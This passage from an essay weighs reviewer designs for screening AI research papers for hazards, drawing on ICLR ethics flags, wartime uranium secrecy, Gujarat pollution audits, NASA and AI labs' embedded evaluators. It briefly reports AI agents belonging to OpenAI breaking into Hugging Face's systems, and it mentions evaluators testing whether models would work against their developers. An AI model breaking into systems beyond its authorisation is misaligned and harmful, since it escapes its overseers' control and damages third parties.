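Suppose a technical peer rates hazards 0.5 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The peer's mean squared error is 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89. An unbiased outsider who understands less might have a standard deviation of 1.2, and so a mean squared error of 1.44. The company should choose the peer unless the peer's bias is larger than about 0.89 points. At that size, the squared bias is roughly 0.80, which equals the gap between the outsider's error (1.44) and the peer's variance (0.64).

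The choice can change if the company asks several people and averages their ratings. Averaging reduces scatter but not a bias that everyone shares. With four reviewers who make independent errors, the peers' mean squared error falls to 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, and the outsiders' falls to 0.36. On these numbers, a company should pick a peer if it can have only one reviewer, but outsiders if it can have four. This result depends on the outsiders making different mistakes. Boudreau and colleagues argue that people with less expertise can't see some of the things that experts see, and averaging won't reveal a danger that all four outsiders miss.

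Mean squared error also treats overestimating and underestimating a hazard as equally bad. Suppose the company holds back any paper rated 7 or higher, and reviewers' errors follow a bell curve. The table shows how likely each reviewer's rating is to get a paper held back, depending on the paper's true hazard.

| True hazard | Right decision | Peer holds it back | Outsider holds it back |
|---|---|---|---|
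| 6.0 | Publish | 3% | 20% |
| 7.5 | Hold back | 50% | 66% |
| 9.0 | Hold back | 97% | 95% |

The peer's ratings are more accurate overall, but the peer lets through half of the moderately dangerous papers, compared with a third for the outsider. The outsider also holds back a fifth of the papers that should be published, which would annoy many authors. The choice of reviewer hardly matters for the most dangerous papers. A company has to decide for itself how many harmless papers it would delay to stop one harmful one, because the formula can't determine that number.

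Nobody appears to have measured these quantities for hazard review. Boudreau and colleagues tested whether scores scatter more among reviewers far from a proposal's topic and found no evidence that they do, which counts against the example. If outsiders rating hazards scatter no more than peers do, even a small bias would make the peer the worse choice. But people who know little about a subject can agree with each other and still be wrong. The distant reviewers in the same experiment also gave systematically higher scores than the experts, so the outsiders in the example may be biased too.

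A company that knows about a peer's bias can still use the peer's advice. Li models a reviewer who gets a personal benefit from funding work in their own area. The reviewer recommends any project whose expected quality is above the committee's standard minus that benefit. If the benefit is small, the committee does best to follow the advice, because it loses little on the few mediocre projects it funds. If the benefit is too large, the advice is worthless and the committee rejects everything, since the average project isn't good enough to fund. In hazard review, most papers are harmless, so a manager who learned nothing from the reviewer would probably do the opposite and publish everything, including the dangerous papers.

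### What authors do when a peer raises an ethical concern

For several years, AI conferences have asked peers to look for ethical problems. In 2021 NeurIPS adopted ethics guidelines, accepted several papers on condition that the authors make changes, and rejected one on ethical grounds. At ICLR, another large machine learning conference, reviewers can tick a box to send a paper for ethics review.

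Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, asked whether these flags change the research. They collected 47,893 ICLR submissions and found 2,498 with a flag. The yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers searched for later versions of these papers, found 446, and compared the part that had worried the reviewer with the same part of the new version.

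| Change in the later version | Papers |
|---|---|
| No visible change related to the concern | 217 |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 |
| Both methods and procedures | 57 |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 |
| Mainly methods, such as data or experiments | 5 |

The authors left the flagged methods and procedures unchanged in 370 of the 446 cases (83%). In the other 76, they made changes such as removing names from data, adding safety tests or restricting who could obtain the data.

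Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. Three authors agreed to interviews. One said that reviews were "mostly to filter out papers", and another compared the process to a coin flip. The third agreed that several concerns were fair but complained that computer science reviewers had focused on one aspect of the work and missed the larger picture. This author seems to have regarded the reviewers as outsiders, even though the conference would call them peers. Nishi and colleagues recommend matching reviewers more closely to a paper's subject.

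Researchers may obey reviewers inside their own company more often than this suggests. Conference reviewers lose their power once they reject a paper, and the next conference may not know about the flag, whereas a reviewer inside a company still works with the authors and can check the next draft. Nishi and colleagues want conferences to require authors to disclose earlier flags, which would give conference reviewers some of the same power. They also suggest an ethics review before the main submission, because authors find it hard to change their data and experiments once the work is done.

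The study has other limits. Ethics flags cover much more than hazard. Of the 25 papers that Nishi and colleagues read closely, nine raised concerns about fairness and discrimination, and six about responsible research practice. Only three of the 25 authors they invited to interviews responded, too few to represent the rest. The study has no comparison group of papers flagged by lawyers or policy staff, who might have been ignored even more often. It also leaves out authors who abandoned a project because of a flag. And it doesn't assess whether the flags were right, so some authors who changed nothing may have had good reasons.

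The study also hints at how well peers notice ethical problems. In most of the 25 histories, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, while the others discussed technical matters. Either most reviewers missed a real problem or one worried too much. If the concerns were real, a company that relies on a single technical peer should expect to miss many similar problems.

### The physicists who withheld papers on uranium

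Szilard's first attempt at secrecy failed. In spring 1939 he and his friends asked physicists in America, Britain, France and Denmark to keep sending their fission papers to journals, so that there would be a record of who was first, but to delay publication. Many agreed, but Frédéric Joliot, who led the French team, refused. Weart reports that Joliot's team disliked secrecy on principle. They also feared that someone would break the agreement and take the credit, and that they would then lose the money to develop nuclear power.

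The French also doubted the agreement because, as far as they knew, it came from two refugees on the edge of Columbia's scientific community. Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. This fits the research on group leaders, which suggests that people may support their leaders even when those leaders treat them unfairly. But a more prestigious sender probably wouldn't have removed the fear of losing credit.

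In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals published. Smyth explains how it worked in his 1945 history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. The National Research Council, a scientific body, set up a Reference Committee for all fields of possible military interest, with a subcommittee on uranium. Breit chaired the subcommittee, and its other members included Eugene Wigner, who had helped Szilard in 1939, and the chemist Harold Urey. Journal editors who doubted whether to print a paper on uranium sent it to Breit. He usually circulated it to the members and then told the editor what they had decided.

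The scheme was voluntary, and Smyth called it "very successful in preventing publication". This is the clearest evidence that peers can refuse their colleagues. The members withheld work that could have made other scientists' careers, and the field's leaders had called secrecy futile and improper only a year earlier. Smyth hoped that journals could print at least some of the papers after the war so that the authors would get credit.

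Smyth had joined the uranium programme in 1941, so he wasn't a neutral judge of the committee's success. He praises it for stopping papers but doesn't say how many it stopped or whether they were dangerous. A committee that blocked everything would have been just as successful by this standard. The number of papers also soon fell almost to zero, because most American physicists had gone into war work.

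The reviewers weren't independent either, although their interests favored secrecy. Five of the subcommittee's six members served on the government's Uranium Committee after President Roosevelt had it reorganized in June 1940, and Breit often consulted the sixth, Wigner. They were reviewing papers for the journals while advising on a project that Germany might copy. A closer parallel in AI would be a senior researcher who withholds a rival team's paper partly because the company wants to keep the method for its next product. Such a reviewer could be strict without being a good judge of harm to outsiders.

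The physicists also had advantages that AI researchers lack. They had a common enemy, and by 1940 the war in Europe had made the danger hard to dismiss. According to Weart, nearly all important American physics papers passed through the office of one editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*. AI researchers can post their work on public preprint archives, which have less oversight than journals and conferences, as Cranor and colleagues note. A company can stop its employees from posting a paper, but not a university team with the same idea. The company's reviewers then face Joliot's problem, since holding a paper back may deny its authors credit without keeping the method secret.

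In February 1946, seven leading scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended releasing research that the bomb project had withheld, provided this would not endanger national security (APS News, 2024). One of the seven, Urey, had spent part of 1940 deciding which uranium papers his colleagues could not publish.

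## Can reviewers be both trusted by researchers and independent of them?

A company choosing a hazard reviewer seems to face a trade-off between trust and independence. Researchers will probably accept a refusal most readily from someone in their own field, but that person may be their friend. A company lawyer is less likely to be a friend, but researchers often suspect lawyers of protecting the company. If every gain in trust reduced independence, the company would have to choose which to have less of.

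But a reviewer's independence depends partly on who picks, pays, promotes and can overrule them, and a company can change all of that while still using researchers as reviewers. A colleague whom the authors nominated, and whose bonus depends on the authors' manager, would find it hard to refuse them. The same colleague could refuse more easily if a research director in another division assigned the paper, set the bonus and heard any complaint. The best evidence that such changes work comes from factories in India.

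### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Industrial plants in Gujarat chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution and reported it to the regulator, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing a customer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative in a two-year experiment.

The researchers left some plants in the old system and moved others, chosen at random, to a new one. In the new system, they randomly assigned each plant an auditor and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant could neither choose its auditor nor reward a lenient one. Independent agencies then back-checked the auditors by repeating a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

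Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants responded by polluting less.

The auditors in both groups belonged to the same profession, so their training can't explain the difference. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the new system introduced them all together. A company that assigned reviewers at random but let the authors' manager set the reviewers' pay might gain much less.

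Plant managers in the study by Duflo and colleagues cut their emissions under the new auditors, presumably because the regulator would now see honest figures and could punish them. The researchers didn't set out to measure whether the managers respected the auditors, but the result suggests that an independent reviewer can do without the goodwill of the people under review, so long as someone with power over them reads the findings.

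Back-checks would be harder to arrange in hazard review. A second auditor can put a probe in the same chimney, but no instrument measures how dangerous a paper is. A company could send a random tenth of its papers to a second reviewer without telling the first reviewer which ones. Frequent disagreement would expose a careless or overly friendly reviewer, though not a danger that both reviewers missed.

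### An engineering authority outside the shuttle programme

NASA received similar advice after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. Foam had come loose on earlier flights that landed safely, and managers had begun to treat it as a maintenance problem. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that the people responsible for the shuttle programme's schedule and budget could also waive its technical requirements. A manager who enforced a requirement would delay their own programme.

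The board proposed a separate engineering authority with the sole power to grant waivers. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Its members would still be engineers, so the shuttle engineers would deal with people who understood the hardware.

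NASA adopted a version of this, making its chief engineer the technical authority. He appointed experienced engineers to act for him on particular systems. After Michael Griffin took over as administrator in 2005, NASA moved the authority into the engineering departments of its field centres. Those departments were still outside the shuttle programme's chain of command, but closer to its daily work.

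In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had fixed another source of loose foam. Griffin overruled them. They recorded their dissent but didn't fight the decision, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and landed safely. The safe landing doesn't prove Griffin was right, since shuttles had also landed safely after foam strikes before the Columbia disaster.

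So the technical authority was not independent of the head of the agency, and perhaps no employee can be. But two senior engineers could say no without answering to the manager whose schedule they were delaying, and the man who overruled them did so openly and took responsibility. An AI company could require a chief executive who wants to release attack code against a reviewer's advice to do the same in writing, so that the board of directors would at least have a record if the code later caused harm.

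### Stanford's hold on research money

NASA's reviewers were all technical people. Stanford University has tried a mixed panel, and *ESR* (2021) describes the panel's first year. Researchers who apply to one of the university's AI grant programmes write a short statement about how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. A panel of academics from computer science, medicine, the humanities and the social sciences responds, sometimes over several rounds. The programme releases no money until the researchers complete the process.

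The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year. It often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, unrepresentative data and dual use (the possibility that someone would use the research to cause harm). In a survey afterwards, 58% of the researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all those surveyed were willing to submit future projects to it.

This is encouraging evidence that AI researchers will listen to a philosopher. In contrast, most researchers whose flagged conference papers Nishi and colleagues followed didn't change their methods or procedures. Timing may explain much of the difference, since the Stanford researchers hadn't started their projects yet. The studies also measured different things, and researchers who say a review influenced them may have changed very little.

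The survey is weaker evidence about how researchers respond to a refusal. The interview script in *ESR* describes the panel's main purpose as working with researchers "to reflect on and design ethics into their research", which is gentler than stopping a paper. The survey also included a question about whether the panel should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, so the extent of its authority was evidently still open to debate. Researchers who say they would submit again also know that their funding depends on submitting.

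Another survey question was whether the review had helped protect the project from public criticism. Some researchers may have welcomed the panel for that reason. This wouldn't make the panel's advice worse, but it would make the researchers' approval weaker evidence in the panel's favor.

Stanford's panel is partly independent of the researchers, who don't choose it, but its members work for the same university. The panel also reviews plans, so it can miss some hazards that appear only in the results. For example, a team trying to make a model more efficient may discover a way around the model's safety training that no panel could have foreseen.

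### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The two largest American AI start-ups have recently invited in reviewers who aren't on their payroll. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised outside evaluators "employee-like access".

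Within a week, Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first evaluator, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Faculty is in much the same position as a Gujarat auditor under the old system, since the company it examines chose it and pays it.

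METR, the nonprofit that had earlier run a pilot assessment at OpenAI, is financially more independent. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that donations fund METR and that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting employee-like access. The team's six members have company computers and office space, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), and Anthropic's staff may talk to them much as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

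Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can demand redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit on a lower tier, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes anything.

Anthropic withholds some information even from METR, including confidential legal advice. If Anthropic's lawyers ran hazard review, METR could face the same difficulty that arose over Meta's slide deck.

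The evaluators had to negotiate for the freedom to publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and controls the text of its report. But OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides whether they get any further access they ask for, and can request redactions. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses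 only internally. It can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings.

Transluce says its access to OpenAI is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to its employees. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

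None of these evaluators has taken on reviewing research papers for hazards. They study how models behave, whether the models would work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them. The terms the companies and evaluators have described don't mention papers awaiting publication. METR may report on Anthropic's safety practices, which could include how the company decides what to publish, but nobody has said METR will look at this.

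A separate METR report on Anthropic, published on 5 November, gives some idea of the disputes outside hazard reviewers could expect. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the company had "redacted a lot", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

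The first of those reasons is company risk and the second is hazard. Anthropic may be sincere about both, but it judged both itself, and readers can't tell which one led it to remove a given sentence. METR could have decided which passages were hazardous and left Anthropic to mark the other redactions as trade secrets. Readers would then have known how much of the report Anthropic was withholding to protect itself.

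### Four ways to organize the review

A company could have hazards reviewed by peers the authors choose, peers assigned from another team, a mixed panel, or outside experts. The table gives one workable version of each.

| Design | Who decides on hazard | Who decides on company risk | Reasons | Who hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peers chosen by the authors | The peers | Lawyers and communications staff | Informal comments | The authors' research manager |
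| Peers assigned from another team | The peers | Lawyers, in a separate decision | Written, for the authors | A research director in charge of neither team |
| Mixed panel | Researchers, a security specialist and a social scientist, by vote | Lawyers, who can advise the panel but have no vote | Written, for the authors and a permanent record | A senior committee with no products to launch |
| Outside experts | The experts | The company, through redactions | Written, and public where that is safe | A committee of the company's board |

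In all four designs, someone other than the hazard reviewers decides on risk to the company. Lawyers can still block a paper on their own grounds, but they would have to state those grounds, and a company that blocked a paper to protect its image couldn't describe the decision as a safety measure.

The first design takes little time and few resources, and most papers are probably harmless enough for it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) recommends a similar approach for conferences and journals, with tougher requirements for papers that peer reviewers consider riskier. The weak point is the person who sorts the papers, because authors who choose a friendly reviewer at that stage may never face a stricter one.

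Assigning peers from another team comes closest to the Gujarat reform. The reviewer is still a researcher, so authors have the same professional reasons to listen. A central budget could pay for the reviewer's time, so that reviewing wouldn't count against the reviewer's own project. The director would have to avoid assigning the authors' rivals as well as their friends. Letting authors strike one name off the list would help with rivals, although at a small laboratory they might strike off the only person who understands the method.

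A mixed panel can catch more kinds of problem, but its technical members may dominate it if the others can't follow the experiments. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute suggests broadening the perspective of technical peers by using the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. Reviewers would consider a piece of research from the positions of different invented people, such as a tenant whose landlord uses the model. This requires almost no extra resources, but a reviewer who has never met a fraudster will probably not imagine one realistically.

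The institute also proposed keeping a record of papers rejected because of their risks, along with each paper's subfield and its authors' employer. In a company, such a record would show whether reviewers had treated a famous team more leniently than a junior one. It would also need to be kept secure, because it would list the company's most dangerous ideas.

Outside experts have the most freedom to refuse, but they have less time and know less about the company. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered "significantly worse" than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A lab that produces several papers a week would need experts on site most of the time.

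Experts who spend most of their time at the company may come to depend on it in other ways. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but another small firm that might get such an offer could hesitate to criticize the buyer.

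### Finding hazards and getting authors to act

A company that uses a popular reviewer may be giving up some skill at finding hazards. Whether that is worth it depends on how many hazards each reviewer finds and how often authors follow their advice. Nobody has measured either, so the numbers here are invented. A technical peer who finds 60% of the hazards in the papers they review, and whose advice authors follow 90% of the time, removes 54% of the hazards (0.6 × 0.9). If an outsider finds 80% but authors follow the outsider's advice only half the time, the outsider removes 40%, so the peer prevents more harm despite finding fewer hazards.

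Now suppose a lenient peer finds only 40% of hazards, perhaps because they don't look very hard at a friend's paper. Authors also follow this peer's advice 90% of the time, so 36% of hazards get addressed, which is fewer than with the outsider. With these numbers, a peer has to find more than about 44% of hazards to be the better choice.

If authors followed 68% of the outsider's advice instead of 50%, the outsider would overtake even the good peer. Judging by the Swedish experiments, an outsider might achieve this by listening to the authors and explaining each request, provided that the authors don't already expect bias.

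The example treats all hazards as equally serious and assumes that authors accept painful changes as readily as easy ones, which is probably false. Of the flagged conference papers that authors revised, most changed mainly in wording. If authors at a company behave the same way, a peer could get 90% of requests accepted and still fail on the few that matter most.

Mandatory review weakens the case for the popular reviewer. An author can ignore advice, but a company can forbid its employees to post a paper or release the code. If the company enforces every request, the result depends only on the reviewer's ability to find hazards, not on authors' opinions of the reviewer. The outsider then removes 80% of hazards, the good peer 60% and the lenient peer 40%. Enforcement has drawbacks, since resentful researchers may leave, but on these numbers the drawbacks would have to be large to outweigh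 the outsider's 20-point lead over the good peer.

### What authors tell the reviewer

A company can enforce only the requests that a reviewer makes, and reviewers can't raise problems they don't know about. Authors usually know more about their work than they put in the draft. They may have noticed that an attack also works on hospital software and left this out as a distraction, even though the code would still work on that software.

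Suppose the draft reveals half of all hazards, and the reviewer learns about the others only if the authors mention them. Suppose also that the authors mention 90% of those others to a peer but 30% to an outsider. The peer then has enough information to spot 95% of all hazards, and the outsider 65%. Each recognizes the same share of those hazards as before.

| Reviewer | Authors may ignore advice | Company enforces every request | Enforced, but authors hold some problems back |
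|---|---|---|---|
| Technical peer | 54% | 60% | 57% |
| Outsider | 40% | 80% | 52% |
| Lenient peer | 36% | 40% | 38% |

The peer is ahead again, by 5 points instead of the original 14. So authors' trust still has some value under mandatory review, but less than when they could ignore the reviewer. The result is fragile, because the outsider would win if authors mentioned more than about 43% of the hidden problems. The experiments on authorities didn't test whether people volunteer damaging facts to an authority they like, so the 90% and the 30% are guesses.

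Whoever the reviewer is, a company can encourage researchers to disclose risks, most simply by asking about them. Research funders often don't ask, as *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out. They tend to ask how a project will benefit the public, which gives applicants little reason to mention harms. In one British experiment, however, nanoscience researchers had to submit a list of risks with their grant applications. Stanford's required statement also prompts researchers to disclose risks, at a stage when they lose very little by admitting a problem.

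Fear of retaliation can keep researchers from speaking openly with independent reviewers. Two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed his account and said it remained committed to working with outside safety organizations.

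Some of OpenAI's new rules may make its employees even more cautious. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though thezvi quotes a further term that lets Apollo say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. OpenAI understandably wants to keep rumours out of Apollo's findings, but an engineer with an awkward fact to report may still prefer to tell a friend on another team instead of Apollo.

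A panel with one peer and one outsider could combine the peer's access with the outsider's judgement. If the two miss hazards independently of each other, together they recognize 92% of those they have the information to spot. If authors spoke to the panel as freely as to the peer alone, it would remove 87% of all hazards. If the outsider's presence made them as guarded as they are with the outsider alone, the figure would drop to 60%, just above the peer's 57%. If, in addition, the peer recognized nothing that the outsider had missed, it would drop to 52%, and the company would do better to use the peer alone. Authors might stay candid if they could talk to the peer privately before the panel met, but the company would then rely on the peer to pass on what they said, and a peer who was also their friend might not.
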